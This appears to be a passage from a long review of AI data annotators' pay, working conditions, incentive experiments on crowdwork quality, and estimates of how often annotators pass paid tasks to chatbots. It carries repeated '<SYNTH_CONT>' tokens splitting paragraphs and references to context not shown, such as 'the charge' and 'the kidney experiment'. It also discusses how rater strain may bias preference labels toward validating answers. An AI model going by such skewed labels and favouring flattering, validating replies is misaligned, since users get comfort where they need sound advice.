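Annotators usually don't know who will use their work, and the buyer is called "the client". One Mercor agreement also limits how people may describe their work, allowing only broad phrases about providing expertise to a leading AI lab. Some annotators are so afraid of breaking the rules that they invent their own names for projects that already have codenames, such as "Poe" for "Raven".

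Vendors have commercial reasons for secrecy. Matthew McMullen, an executive who joined the industry in the mid-2010s, argued in *You Could Be Next* that it also keeps pay down, because annotators who can't show their past work can't ask for what they are worth. Secrecy also makes careful work harder, because an annotator who doesn't know what a label is for has to guess which standard to apply.

Projects also stop without warning. Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on it for the deposit on a flat. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project in which about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour, although it had told them the work would last until the end of the year. It then invited them to "Nova", the same job at $16 an hour. Nova had no team leaders to ask for help, and people could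 no longer message each other directly. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that people in those states who were already on the project could continue at $16 if they wished.

The interruptions come partly from the way developers buy data. A developer might find that its model is weak in chemistry and order a batch from a vendor. The vendor's chemists then stop work while the developer trains on the batch and checks the result. If the next order is slightly different, each task may take longer than the vendor budgeted for, and the vendor cuts pay or allows less time per task to make up the difference. A senior employee at a large data company said developers tell vendors little, and vendors pass that uncertainty on to annotators. So conditions can get worse even at a vendor that means to treat people well. Katya's third project added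 harder work without extending the time limit and paid $8 an hour less, and nearly every Mercor worker in the report described the same decline.

Annotators work odd hours because tasks arrive irregularly. Mercor offered Katya her second project at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, with a call 45 minutes later, and she worked until she couldn't stay awake. When new tasks arrived, people on the project stopped whatever they were doing to claim them before they ran out. Others exchanged advice on Slack about staying awake. Annotators this tired presumably rate conversations less carefully than they would when rested, though no one in the report measured this.

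Vendors dismiss people in much the same way. On Data Annotation Tech, the platform of Surge AI, an annotator may log in to find no tasks and a support button that doesn't work. Annotators call this "the dash of death". According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic employees learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning. In the union's survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, almost always without pay. One annotator at Outlier was suspended for three months for violating community guidelines. Emails to support brought only what looked like an automated reply, and the suspension ended after a friendly manager stepped in. An annotator on Amazon's Mechanical Turk told the union that platforms say they reveal little about suspensions to keep out scammers. But withholding the reasons also prevents honest annotators from correcting what they did wrong.

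### What companies reply, and why people stay

Mercor doesn't dispute that its projects can stop at any time. Its spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, called the work "project based contract work" and said many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That is a fair response about cancelled projects, but it doesn't explain why the same work should pay 24% less under a new name. Plaintiffs in three class actions filed against Mercor in the six months before the report argue that it controls people too closely to call them independent contractors, who have no right to overtime, sick pay or paid breaks.

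Scale AI told AFP that its pay bands are clear and that it offers at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. It also said it warns people about disturbing topics, lets them stop a task at any point and provides a support line. However, AFP reported that another Scale AI subsidiary, Remotasks, pays about one US cent for tasks that can take several hours. The two accounts can't both be true of the same tasks, and AFP doesn't say which is right.

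Google told Fraizer that Hitachi, as the employer, is responsible for working conditions, and told Bansal that ratings are one of many measures of how well its systems work and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". If so, hurried ratings don't train Gemini directly, although they could still mislead the engineers who decide what to change. The annotators' accounts suggest that they did more than rate answers. Ricardo Levario, one of the first super raters, often rewrote the AI's answers and drafted detailed instructions that Google used in training. GlobalLogic declined to comment to either reporter.

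Not all annotators want to leave. Respondents to the union's survey liked working from home at hours they chose, and 34% reported a disability. Some can't work in an ordinary workplace, including one GlobalLogic contractor who had moved online after catching Covid three times in a campus job. Others enjoyed the work itself. Katya liked her first project and called the pay very good. Another GlobalLogic annotator was proud of how skilled she had become at judging a model's accuracy and tone, but then her tasks changed without notice.

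At the higher rates, annotation can provide a good living, at least for a time. A playwright in The Verge's report was making $10,000 a month. Sara Kubik, a lawyer who runs her own practice, takes work from Mercor when business is slow. *The Newest Gig Economy* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reposted by The Lowdown Blog, reports that she finds it rewarding. Kubik can turn down a bad project because she has other income, whereas Chris had none, which probably explains much of the difference between their accounts.

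### Who is low-paid

"Low-paid" fairly describes many annotators in poorer countries, as well as Americans who earn $12 to $16 an hour and are not paid for time spent waiting or training. It fits a super rater earning $21 an hour less well, although Fraizer notes that this is well below the average for Americans with similar qualifications. It is wrong for a doctor or lawyer earning $100 an hour or more, even if the job is insecure.

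No one has published a reliable count of the people in each group. Casilli, who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that most live in low-wage countries, so low pay is probably widespread. This doesn't show how much of the training data for the latest chatbots comes from low-paid workers, because many of them label images, moderate social media or do other jobs that don't involve a chatbot's answers.

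Demand for experts has raised the top rates, but it has done less for the typical person's earnings than the advertisements suggest. According to The Star, Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. That is an average of about $133 each, or roughly three hours' work at $45 an hour. Some of those contractors have other jobs and want only a few hours, but The Verge reported that others were pleading with supervisors for more.

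Complaints about how the work is organised have broader support than complaints about pay. Almost all of this support is testimony from people who chose to speak: Bansal's ten, the more than 30 in The Verge's report, and the union's volunteers. Satisfied annotators had less reason to come forward, and confidentiality agreements discourage everyone from speaking. But people at different vendors, on very different pay rates, independently describe shrinking time limits and sudden dismissals. McMullen and the senior employee at another data company, who see the business from the management side, confirm the secrecy and the lack of commitments. Higher-paid workers have similar complaints. The retail specialist whose time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half and the lawyer who complained of 6am messages were both experts at Mercor.

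## Whether better pay and conditions produce better labels

Higher pay sometimes improves annotators' work but often makes no difference to it. Researchers have tested this for years, mostly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The way people are paid, and what they stand to lose by doing a bad job, seem to matter more than the amount.

### Paying more for the same task

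In 2009, Mason and Watts paid Mechanical Turk workers different amounts to put images in order and to find words in grids of letters. Better-paid workers chose to do more tasks but didn't do them any better. One possible reason is that people judge what a job is worth from the pay on offer. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013) points out that Mason and Watts's workers thought a fair price was somewhat above whatever they were getting, so the better-paid workers didn't feel more generously treated. The payment scheme did affect quality. Paying for each completed word puzzle produced better work, for less money, than paying for each word found.

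In 2011, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues also found, in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*, that higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. Presenting a task as a way of helping others did more to improve quality. Annotators who don't know who the client is or what the project is for can't get much of that motivation.

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, did find that workers did better when they were paid more regardless of performance. They planted 20 spelling mistakes in articles of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 workers to find them for 50 cents. Some workers learned after accepting the job that they would get another dollar whatever they found. These workers found an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those paid only 50 cents. In a second experiment, the researchers assigned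 800 workers to four pay schemes for spotting small differences between pairs of images. Workers paid a flat $1.50 again did better than those paid 50 cents.

Ho and colleagues think this happened because workers feared that the buyer would reject bad work and pay nothing, as buyers on Mechanical Turk can. With $1.50 at stake, a worker has more reason to avoid rejection than with 50 cents. To test the idea, they promised some workers the basic payment for finding a single mistake. Without a bonus, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than people who had no such promise. The researchers describe a worker as choosing the level of quality, q, that makes the following as large as possible:

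expected benefit = base pay × chance of receiving it at q + bonus × chance of receiving it at q − cost of working at q

Workers guess their own chances of being paid. Higher base pay improves work only if the worker believes that better work makes payment more likely. For someone who enjoys doing the job well, the extra effort can even be a benefit.

In *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) used a task that is closer to preference labelling because it had no right answer. They paid 364 Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 to follow a simulated election campaign, read about the candidates and vote, which could take an hour. They found no consistent effect of pay on how many attention checks people passed, how much they read or how they judged the candidates. Of the people paid $2, 88% passed one check partway through and 86% passed another,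 while everyone paid more passed both. But the difference wasn't statistically significant and didn't last into the second half, when tiredness should have made it larger. With 70 to 99 people at each pay level, the study could have missed a small effect.

### Bonuses for good work

Buyers can also pay extra only for good work. In another version of the proofreading experiment, Ho and colleagues offered workers a $1 bonus if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that others had found. Workers offered this bonus also found 1.3 more mistakes than those offered no bonus, or 6.5 percentage points more in an article with 20 mistakes. This cost the researchers an average of 97 cents a worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the extra dollar. In the image task, the group offered this bonus did better than all the others.

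The bonus has to be large enough to notice. Five cents made little or no difference, while in a comparison of several amounts, workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. The target also has to look achievable. A bonus for finding everything that other workers had found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some people gave up.

Bonuses did not improve accuracy on two other tasks. Among 220 people copying out handwritten text, those without a bonus already got 95% of the words right, so there was little room to improve. Another 400 people transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents. Those without a bonus got only about 75% of the words right, but none of the three bonus schemes helped, perhaps because listening harder doesn't help someone who can't make out an accent.

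Ho and colleagues call a task **effort-responsive** if people can do it better by trying harder. They suggest running a small trial to see whether people who take longer give better answers. In proofreading, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found, but in transcription, time had no significant relation to accuracy. Checking a chatbot's 500-word answer for false claims is probably effort-responsive, because looking up each claim takes time. A bonus is much less likely to help an annotator check an answer on astrophysics if they don't know the subject.

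A more recent comparison points the same way. *ChatBench* (2025) had people answer test questions alone or with a chatbot's help. In a first trial, 100 participants got $5 for finishing. A second trial added a small bonus for correct answers. Average accuracy on mathematics was higher with the bonus in 19 of 27 comparisons, and conversations with the chatbot were slightly longer. The researchers worried that the bonus would tempt people to look up answers on Google or ask ChatGPT, but saw no evidence of it. The results are only a hint that bonuses helped, because the trials were separate and the comparisons overlapped.

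### Fairness and pay cuts

Perhaps pay affects quality only when people think it is fair. In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) paid 152 Mechanical Turk workers either 40 cents or $1 for a session expected to take eight minutes, or about $3 or $7.50 an hour. The workers had to click a moving button as often as they could in two minutes and follow an unexpected instruction hidden in a paragraph. They then rated the fairness of their pay on a five-point scale, with an average of 2.9 for the lower rate and 3.6 for the higher one.

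Higher pay had no significant overall effect on either task, but Ye and colleagues conclude that it improved clicking indirectly, by making people feel fairly paid. In their estimates, higher pay raised the fairness rating by 0.75 points, and each point was associated with 5.6 more clicks, an indirect gain of about 4.2 clicks. But among workers who gave the same fairness rating, those who were paid more made about 7.8 fewer clicks. This more than offset the gain, leaving a net difference of 3.6 fewer clicks, out of an average of 147, which could easily be due to chance.

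Another weakness of the fairness result is that good performance may have made people feel fairly paid. They rated their pay after doing the tasks, and one of the three statements they rated was "My payment is justified given my performance." Someone who had just clicked quickly might agree more readily. The experiment did not vary perceived fairness while holding pay constant. The clearest benefit of better pay was that workers were more satisfied.

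The evidence on changes in pay is stronger. Yin and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers two similar tasks in a row, each with base pay of one cent plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for good work. In one version workers clicked buttons, and in the other they had to find five differences between two pictures. The analysis covered 1,000 workers in each version. When the bonus stayed the same across both tasks, its size made no difference to quality. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have got people to do their best.

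Changing the bonus between tasks affected how well people worked. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found 0.76 fewer differences in the second picture, relative to the first, than workers who stayed on 32 cents. They also declined by 0.62 more than workers who stayed on 4 cents, although both groups were now working for the same pay. Raising the bonus from 4 cents to 32 had a smaller effect, a gain of 0.30 over workers who stayed on 4 cents. The analysis excluded workers who couldn't say afterwards how their bonus had changed, so the effect across all workers was probably smaller.

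This experimental result matches annotators' complaints best, since vendors cut rates for work people are already doing. But Yin and colleagues cut the bonus by half or more over a few minutes. When Mercor offered the same work for 24% less, people had time to get used to the new rate or quit.

### Feedback from visible gold questions

Annotators sometimes do poor work because they don't know what the buyer wants, and higher pay won't fix that. A gold question is a test that usually looks like any other task, and the annotator never finds out it was a test. A *visible* gold question also looks like an ordinary task, but after the annotator submits an answer, it shows the correct answer and the annotator's mistakes.

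In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues compared this with four other ways of improving work. In the study, carried out at Amazon, people drew boxes around every face in photographs containing one to 14 faces. The score is the average overlap with the correct boxes, out of 100, and a missed face counts as zero. Average pay was about 4 cents a face throughout.

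| How the work was organised | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard: one flat rate for photos with few faces, another for photos with many | 73.7 |
| Visible gold: one such question for every four ordinary tasks | 75.5 |
| Splitting photos into jobs of up to three faces | 67.5 or 71.7, depending on how the faces were first located |
| Pay set in advance by the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Four cents up front, the rest as a bonus for correctly boxed faces | 59.5 |
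| Several people adding to the same photo in turn | 55.6 |

Only visible gold improved on the standard arrangement. The poor result for the bonus doesn't contradict Ho and colleagues' findings, because the bonus replaced most of the normal pay instead of adding to it. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that workers were unwilling to do a long job for 4 cents and the promise of a bonus. The study didn't test whether higher pay improves quality, because it kept pay per face about the same.

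The researchers then tried to strengthen visible gold. A bonus for accurate answers worked no better than a warning that people who did poor work would lose future tasks. The best version, which scored 79.3, had more gold questions at the start, displayed a running accuracy score, paid bonuses at set levels and blocked people who kept failing. Because the researchers made all these changes together, we can't tell how much of the gain came from feedback.

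Some of the improvement may also have come from a change in who did the work. Many workers left after a few tasks once they met visible gold questions, which the researchers took as a good sign. A buyer gets better labels whether careless workers leave or improve, but these are different effects. The samples were also small. Only 24 people worked under the standard arrangement, so a few unusually good or bad workers could have moved the average.

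Visible gold should suit annotators who check facts or apply a company's style guide, because these tasks have correct answers that someone can write down and explain. If the task asks for annotators' opinions, visible gold would teach them to repeat whatever view the developer had marked as correct.

### Rewarding effort on preference labels

A bonus for quality needs a measure of quality, and preference labels make that difficult. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe an annotator who judges a pair of answers properly with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If careful people choose answer A with probability p, then:

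chance that this annotator chooses A = θ × p + (1 − θ) ÷ 2

Suppose an annotator guesses at random on one label in five. On a pair where 95% of careful people would choose A, this annotator chooses A 86% of the time, and a buyer could notice the gap after enough questions. On a pair where careful people split 60 to 40, the annotator chooses A 58% of the time, which is almost impossible to tell from 60%. Gold questions for preferences should therefore have nearly certain answers. Liu and colleagues add that these questions should look like ordinary tasks, since otherwise annotators could work carefully only on them.

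They also work out how well a bonus for passing such a test can perform. Because the annotator knows about the test and adjusts their effort to it, the gap between this arrangement and an ideal one, in which the company could observe effort directly, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Using four times as many questions cuts the gap by a little more than half. In experiments on Prolific, the chosen gold questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than ordinary attention checks did. This makes it easier to decide who should get a bonus, but it doesn't show how much the bonus improves the labels.

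A related paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *How Humans Help LLMs*, proposes basing annotators' bonuses on how consistent their own answers are, which requires no answer key. But an annotator could earn the bonus by always picking the longer answer, and an honest annotator with a weak preference might lose it. Even the attentive participants in the kidney experiment sometimes contradicted themselves.

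### When is cheating worth it?

These experiments involve a few cents or dollars, but an annotator who expects months of work has more to lose. A simple calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much this matters. The annotator's shortcut in this example could be skimming an answer or giving the whole task to a chatbot.

Suppose the shortcut saves 12 minutes and the annotator could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. The time saved is worth $3. The annotation job pays $20 an hour and should last another 400 hours, so keeping it is worth $5 × 400 = $2,000 more than the alternative. If the vendor catches the shortcut and removes the annotator, they lose that $2,000. Cheating stops being worthwhile when:

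chance of removal × value of keeping the job > value of the time saved

Here the chance only has to exceed $3 ÷ $2,000, or 0.15%, for each task. If the annotator expects only 10 more hours of work, the job is worth just $50 more than the alternative, and the chance has to exceed $3 ÷ $50, or 6%.

| Hourly pay | Best alternative | Hours expected | Value of keeping the job | Value of 12 minutes | Chance of removal needed |
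|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15 | 400 | $2,000 | $3 | 0.15% |
| $20 | $15 | 10 | $50 | $3 | 6% |
| $100 | $95 | 10 | $50 | $19 | 38% |
| $2 | $1 | 400 | $400 | $0.20 | 0.05% |

The threat of losing a job deters annotators only if the job pays more than they could earn elsewhere. Otherwise they lose no income by being fired, and even certain detection won't deter them. The number of hours matters just as much as the rate, so an expert on $100 an hour for a short project is the hardest to deter, and a person on $2 an hour is the easiest. Economists call pay above the going rate an efficiency wage when an employer offers it to make people value the job.

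Although none of this justifies paying $2 an hour, it suggests that vendors lose a cheap way to discourage shortcuts when they cancel projects without warning. Annotators who expect no further work have little to lose by taking shortcuts.

Dismissals that seem arbitrary have a similar effect, because the deterrent is the extra risk that cheating brings. If a vendor removes 0.2% of cheats after each task but also removes 0.1% of honest annotators by mistake, cheating adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Cheating is then profitable again, because the added risk is below the 0.15% needed in the first example.

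Strict deadlines raise the gain from cheating. If a two-hour task at $20 an hour is about to expire unpaid, a shortcut could save the worker's $40. Even if the worker had 400 hours of future work to lose, the chance of removal would then need to be at least 2% to deter cheating.

The calculation assumes that annotators care only about money and correctly guess their chances of being caught. Many would do careful work anyway, out of pride or honesty, and others probably misjudge the risk. Two of the experiments fit its basic logic. Workers put in less effort when Ho and colleagues guaranteed their pay, and in the Amazon study a warning about future tasks worked as well as a bonus. But neither study tested an offer of hundreds of hours of work, so the claim about job security is still a prediction.

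### Strain and tiredness

Incentives can't do much for an annotator who is too tired or upset to judge well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that strain could also push labels in a particular direction. It hypothesizes that people under prolonged psychological strain prefer answers that immediately comfort the user and fully validate their feelings over answers that move on to advice.

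In the paper's invented example, 20% of labels come from annotators in this state, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, so that answer's share of all labels rises by three percentage points. Buying more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because the errors are in the same direction. If annotators share a vendor, a schedule and the same upsetting material, their judgements may also be so similar that 1,000 annotators provide no more independent information than about 50 unconnected people.

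The paper didn't measure whether better pay or conditions improve labels. It sets out five predictions and a plan for an audit. The most direct prediction is that the longer annotators work with distressing content, the more they prefer answers that validate the user. Testing this would require records that vendors and developers keep private. The proposed pilot study would give 200 prompts to three versions of an openly available model to check whether the paper's measures of emotional style work. Even a positive result wouldn't show that strain on annotators caused the style. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. An experiment could compare the same people's ratings under calm and stressful conditions, though the paper says this would need ethical review.

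There is slightly better evidence that ordinary tiredness lowers label quality. In the Amazon study, quality fell as people completed more tasks under the standard arrangement, but held steady when visible gold questions kept appearing. Boredom could explain the decline as well as fatigue could. People in the study could also stop whenever they liked, which is not a comfortable option for annotators trying to claim tasks before they run out.

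### What short experiments miss

The experiments give only weak support to the claim that low pay by itself makes annotators careless. They are less useful for a vendor choosing between paying $15 and $40 an hour, because they measure how hard a given person works. Ho and colleagues assigned workers to pay rates before offering them the image task, so that the better-paid version wouldn't attract different people. This is the right way to isolate effort, but attracting different people is one of the main reasons to offer higher pay. A nurse who would ignore a $15 job might apply at $40, and a bonus won't give a less qualified annotator the nurse's knowledge. Andersen and Lau checked whether pay changed who took part and found no clear demographic differences, but they couldn't measure how experienced people were.

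Pay and conditions also affect who stays. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports on a project to write detailed descriptions of videos. Its annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on test questions, and training them was the largest single cost. A vendor that drives people away after a month would usually lose them before they reached that accuracy. The project paid bonuses for accurate work and promoted people to reviewer after three good batches, or about 100 videos. It didn't compare this system with a worse one, so we can't tell how much the incentives helped.

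The experimental tasks were also short. Ho and colleagues' tasks took nine minutes on average, while an expert may spend hours on one rubric. None of the pay experiments varied a deadline, even though shrinking time limits are among annotators' most common complaints. People who took longer over proofreading found more mistakes. This suggests that shorter time limits would lower quality but doesn't prove it, because careful people may work more slowly.

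Most of these experiments also took place before workers could give the task to a chatbot. When Ho and colleagues paid a bonus for finding spelling mistakes, the obvious way to earn it was to read more carefully. A worker today could paste the article into a chatbot and get a list in seconds. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the kinds of task that economists use to measure human effort. Promising the models money made no consistent difference to their accuracy, even when they were told to act as human participants. If an annotator gives the work to a chatbot, a bonus can therefore affect only what the annotator does, such as checking the answer before submitting it. The bonus could even encourage annotators to use a chatbot, if they think that makes them more likely to earn it.

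## How often annotators pass their work to models

Estimates of the share of people who hand paid writing tasks to AI models run from under 10% to over 80%. Nearly all come from academics who hire people on Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The evidence from commercial projects that train chatbots consists of leaked documents and accounts by annotators who lost their jobs, and it isn't enough to estimate a rate. Part of the third premise of the charge is that poor pay and conditions lead annotators to hand their work to models, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that they do it.

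### The first measurements

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words. They ran the task around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. They expected it to take about four minutes, so the pay was roughly $15 an hour. A chatbot can easily do this tedious task. Ribeiro had set people a similar one for a 2019 paper, so the team already had summaries that ChatGPT couldn't have written. After removing duplicates, they had 46 new summaries by 44 workers.

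The team then trained a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that ChatGPT wrote a text. Its training examples were older human summaries and summaries that the researchers had ChatGPT write. On examples it hadn't seen, it was right 99% of the time. The researchers counted a new summary as written by ChatGPT if its probability was above 50%, which gave 21 out of 46, or 46%. Raising the cut-off to 98% gave 15, or 33%. The paper's headline range of 33–46% reflects only these two cut-offs. The statistical uncertainty is larger because the sample was small, and the confidence intervals range from 20% to 61%.

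The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which they withheld from the classifier so they could use them to check its results. Workers typed five of the summaries entirely by hand, and the classifier labelled all five as human. Workers pasted some text into the other 41, but many had pasted phrases from the abstract itself. In 13 of these, the longest passage matching the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, so the new text must have come from somewhere else. The classifier labelled ten of the 13 as written by a model.

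The following month the team, joined by researchers from Prolific and Microsoft, tried the same task on Prolific. The resulting paper, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), covers two experiments. In the first, 161 people wrote summaries without any instructions about AI. Estimates of model use ranged from 33% to 35%, depending on how the researchers turned the classifier's probabilities into a count. The model-written summaries were more alike than the human ones but kept more of the abstract's keywords, so a buyer could easily have taken them for good work.

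The second experiment tested ways of preventing this. The researchers divided 720 people into nine groups. Some got a direct request not to use AI models, some got only a hint that the researchers wanted human work, and others got neither. They also made copying harder for some people by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gave the results for all nine groups in a preprint of the same title. In the table, the first figure is the classifier's estimate of model use, and the figure in brackets is the share of people who later admitted using ChatGPT.

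| | Normal text | Text as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% (15.8%) | 21.5% (10.4%) | 24.1% (4.9%) |
| Hint | 28.5% (13.2%) | 19.8% (6.6%) | 19.3% (3.6%) |
| Direct request | 24.0% (3.0%) | 15.9% (6.6%) | 15.8% (9.1%) |

A direct request combined with an image cut estimated model use from 27.6% to 15.9%, or about one person in six. The hint made no significant difference. The direct request alone lowered the estimate by less than four percentage points, while the share who admitted it fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, so the request seems to have changed what people would admit more than what they did.

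Another reason admissions are unreliable is that some people who use models don't admit it. The researchers looked for two strict signs of model use: finishing faster than a person feasibly could, and pasting in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of the 31 people who showed these signs admitted using a model. If that is typical, researchers who only ask annotators will miss about two-thirds of model users.

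### Surveys since then

Even so, one of the best-known figures relies on people's own admissions. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) found that 34% of participants said they had used models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. About 800 people on the research platform Prolific took part, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school. The researchers promised them that an admission wouldn't affect their chances of joining future studies.

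The 34% figure is the share of people who ever use a model, so the share of answers produced with one must be lower. According to Zulkey, about a quarter of participants used models sometimes, and fewer than 10% did so very frequently. Suppose that 25% of people use a model for one answer in five and another 9% use one for four answers in five. People would then use models for about 12% of all answers. These frequencies are invented, and people who hide their use would push the true figure up.

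Researchers can avoid relying on honesty by comparing answers from before and after ChatGPT. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, did this with seven surveys, mostly from Mechanical Turk. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether each answer looked machine-made. On average it flagged 6% of answers in four surveys from 2021, which must be false alarms, and 31% in three surveys from 2023 and 2024. To get from the share flagged to the true share:

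share flagged = true share × share of machine-made answers caught + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If GPT-3.5 caught every machine-made answer, the true share in the later surveys would be about 26%. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the old answers and 54% of the new ones, which gives 20% by the same calculation. Across all four detectors the researchers tried, the estimates range from 20% to 32%. The true share would be higher than these estimates if the detectors missed some machine-made text. However, GPT-3.5's false alarm rate varied from 1% to 14% between the older surveys, so part of the rise in flagged answers could come from a change of subject or participants.

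Some researchers record copying and pasting instead. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added tests for bots, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste. They offer both numbers only as an illustration. As an estimate of model use, 45% is probably too high, because people also copy a word to look it up or paste an answer they wrote elsewhere. The 4.7% figure is probably too low, since a participant can photograph the screen and type in a chatbot's reply.

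In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) used a stricter version of this test in July and August 2025. They paid people $1.25 for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, or $15 an hour. They suspected model use if someone copied at least ten words out of the survey and pasted at least ten words in from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using a model. They suspected 4 of 50 people on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). Both groups lived in the United States and had approval ratings above 98% for their past work.

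The Prolific sample had only 50 people, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 2% and 19%. The measured figure could also miss some people who used a model, and none of the 150 people who took a version of the survey on Prolific admitted using one. The 49 Mechanical Turk participants may not all be separate people. About 41% of them, compared with none on Prolific, connected from closely related internet addresses. This suggests that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were working together or that one person was running several accounts.

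The 8% figure isn't evidence that model use on Prolific has fallen since 2023, because the task was different. Giving an opinion about drones is easier and less tedious than summarising a medical abstract, so workers are less tempted to use a model for it. The rise on Mechanical Turk is more striking because the figure was much higher despite the less tempting task.

Nearly all of this involves people copying text to and from a chatbot. An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) report in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that estimates of such agent use remain low on most platforms, but they warn that falling costs may soon make those estimates outdated.

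Researchers who buy the data have noticed the problem too. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, of whom 100 had collected written answers from paid participants. Of these 100, 58 had used participants to evaluate models' output and 38 to produce training data. Forty-four said they had seen participants use AI models.

That 44% is a share of researchers, so it can't be compared with the other figures. A researcher who saw one suspicious answer in a thousand counts the same as one who saw hundreds, and others may have missed such answers. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to report them (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies. Most of the 44 researchers who reported them relied on impressions, such as a style that seemed machine-like or an unusually quick answer. Only nine had participants who volunteered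 that they had used AI. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had themselves used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

### Ratings and comparisons

These figures are all for written answers, but many annotators are paid to rate or compare answers instead. None of these studies measured how often annotators get those judgements from a model. This is hard to detect, partly because a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that most detection methods work on text and are unsuitable for multiple-choice labels.

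Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that people had understood a paragraph. Only 67% of the suspected model users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else, even though ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered it correctly when the researchers tried them. Xu and Malkin think that some people gave the open questions to a chatbot and clicked through the rest themselves without paying attention. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so the gap could also reflect careless work there in general.

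For a simple rating, clicking at random is quicker than asking a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) cites a contractor who has trained models for several companies and who said they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. A vendor could stop all chatbot use and still receive labels like these.

Commercial comparisons often take more work than one click, though. GlobalLogic's annotators have to fact-check long answers, and Project Lily's contractors have to write critiques. An annotator can paste two long answers into a chatbot in seconds and get back a verdict and a written reason, which random clicking can't provide. Annotators doing this kind of work therefore probably use models at a rate closer to that for writing tasks than to that for simple ratings, but this is a guess based on their incentives.

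### Scale AI and OpenAI's contractors

The earliest detailed case from commercial training work involves Scale AI and its former client Google. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells an Inc. magazine report on internal documents the magazine had obtained from Scale AI. A programme called Bulba Experts was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors flooded it with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, a term that covered gibberish, wrong information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing.

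Former contractors told Inc. that spammers often got paid anyway, and that some came back after the company caught them by disguising their location. A former manager of the review queue said that clients asked for people with certain degrees, but nobody checked the degrees. The manager also remembered another department assigning 800 spammers to their team at once.

Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies. It said the documents showed that its safeguards caught spam and removed it "before anything goes to customers". Most of the story is about what contributors submitted, and the reply is about what Google received, so the reply doesn't contradict most of the story. The former manager said there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, so some of the spam probably got through, though Landymore gives no figure.

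In September 2026, Cox reported that vendors had dismissed several contractors for using AI on OpenAI projects. He interviewed three people who had worked on the projects, two of whom knew of such dismissals, and saw internal documents. One contractor said that people used AI "all the time", and that in a group of thousands the company had caught "tons". Another, who had been dismissed for using AI, showed him what they said was the termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

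Neither report gives a rate, and counting the dismissals wouldn't produce one either. The number of people a vendor dismisses depends on how good it is at catching them:

number dismissed = number using models × chance of being caught + number dismissed by mistake

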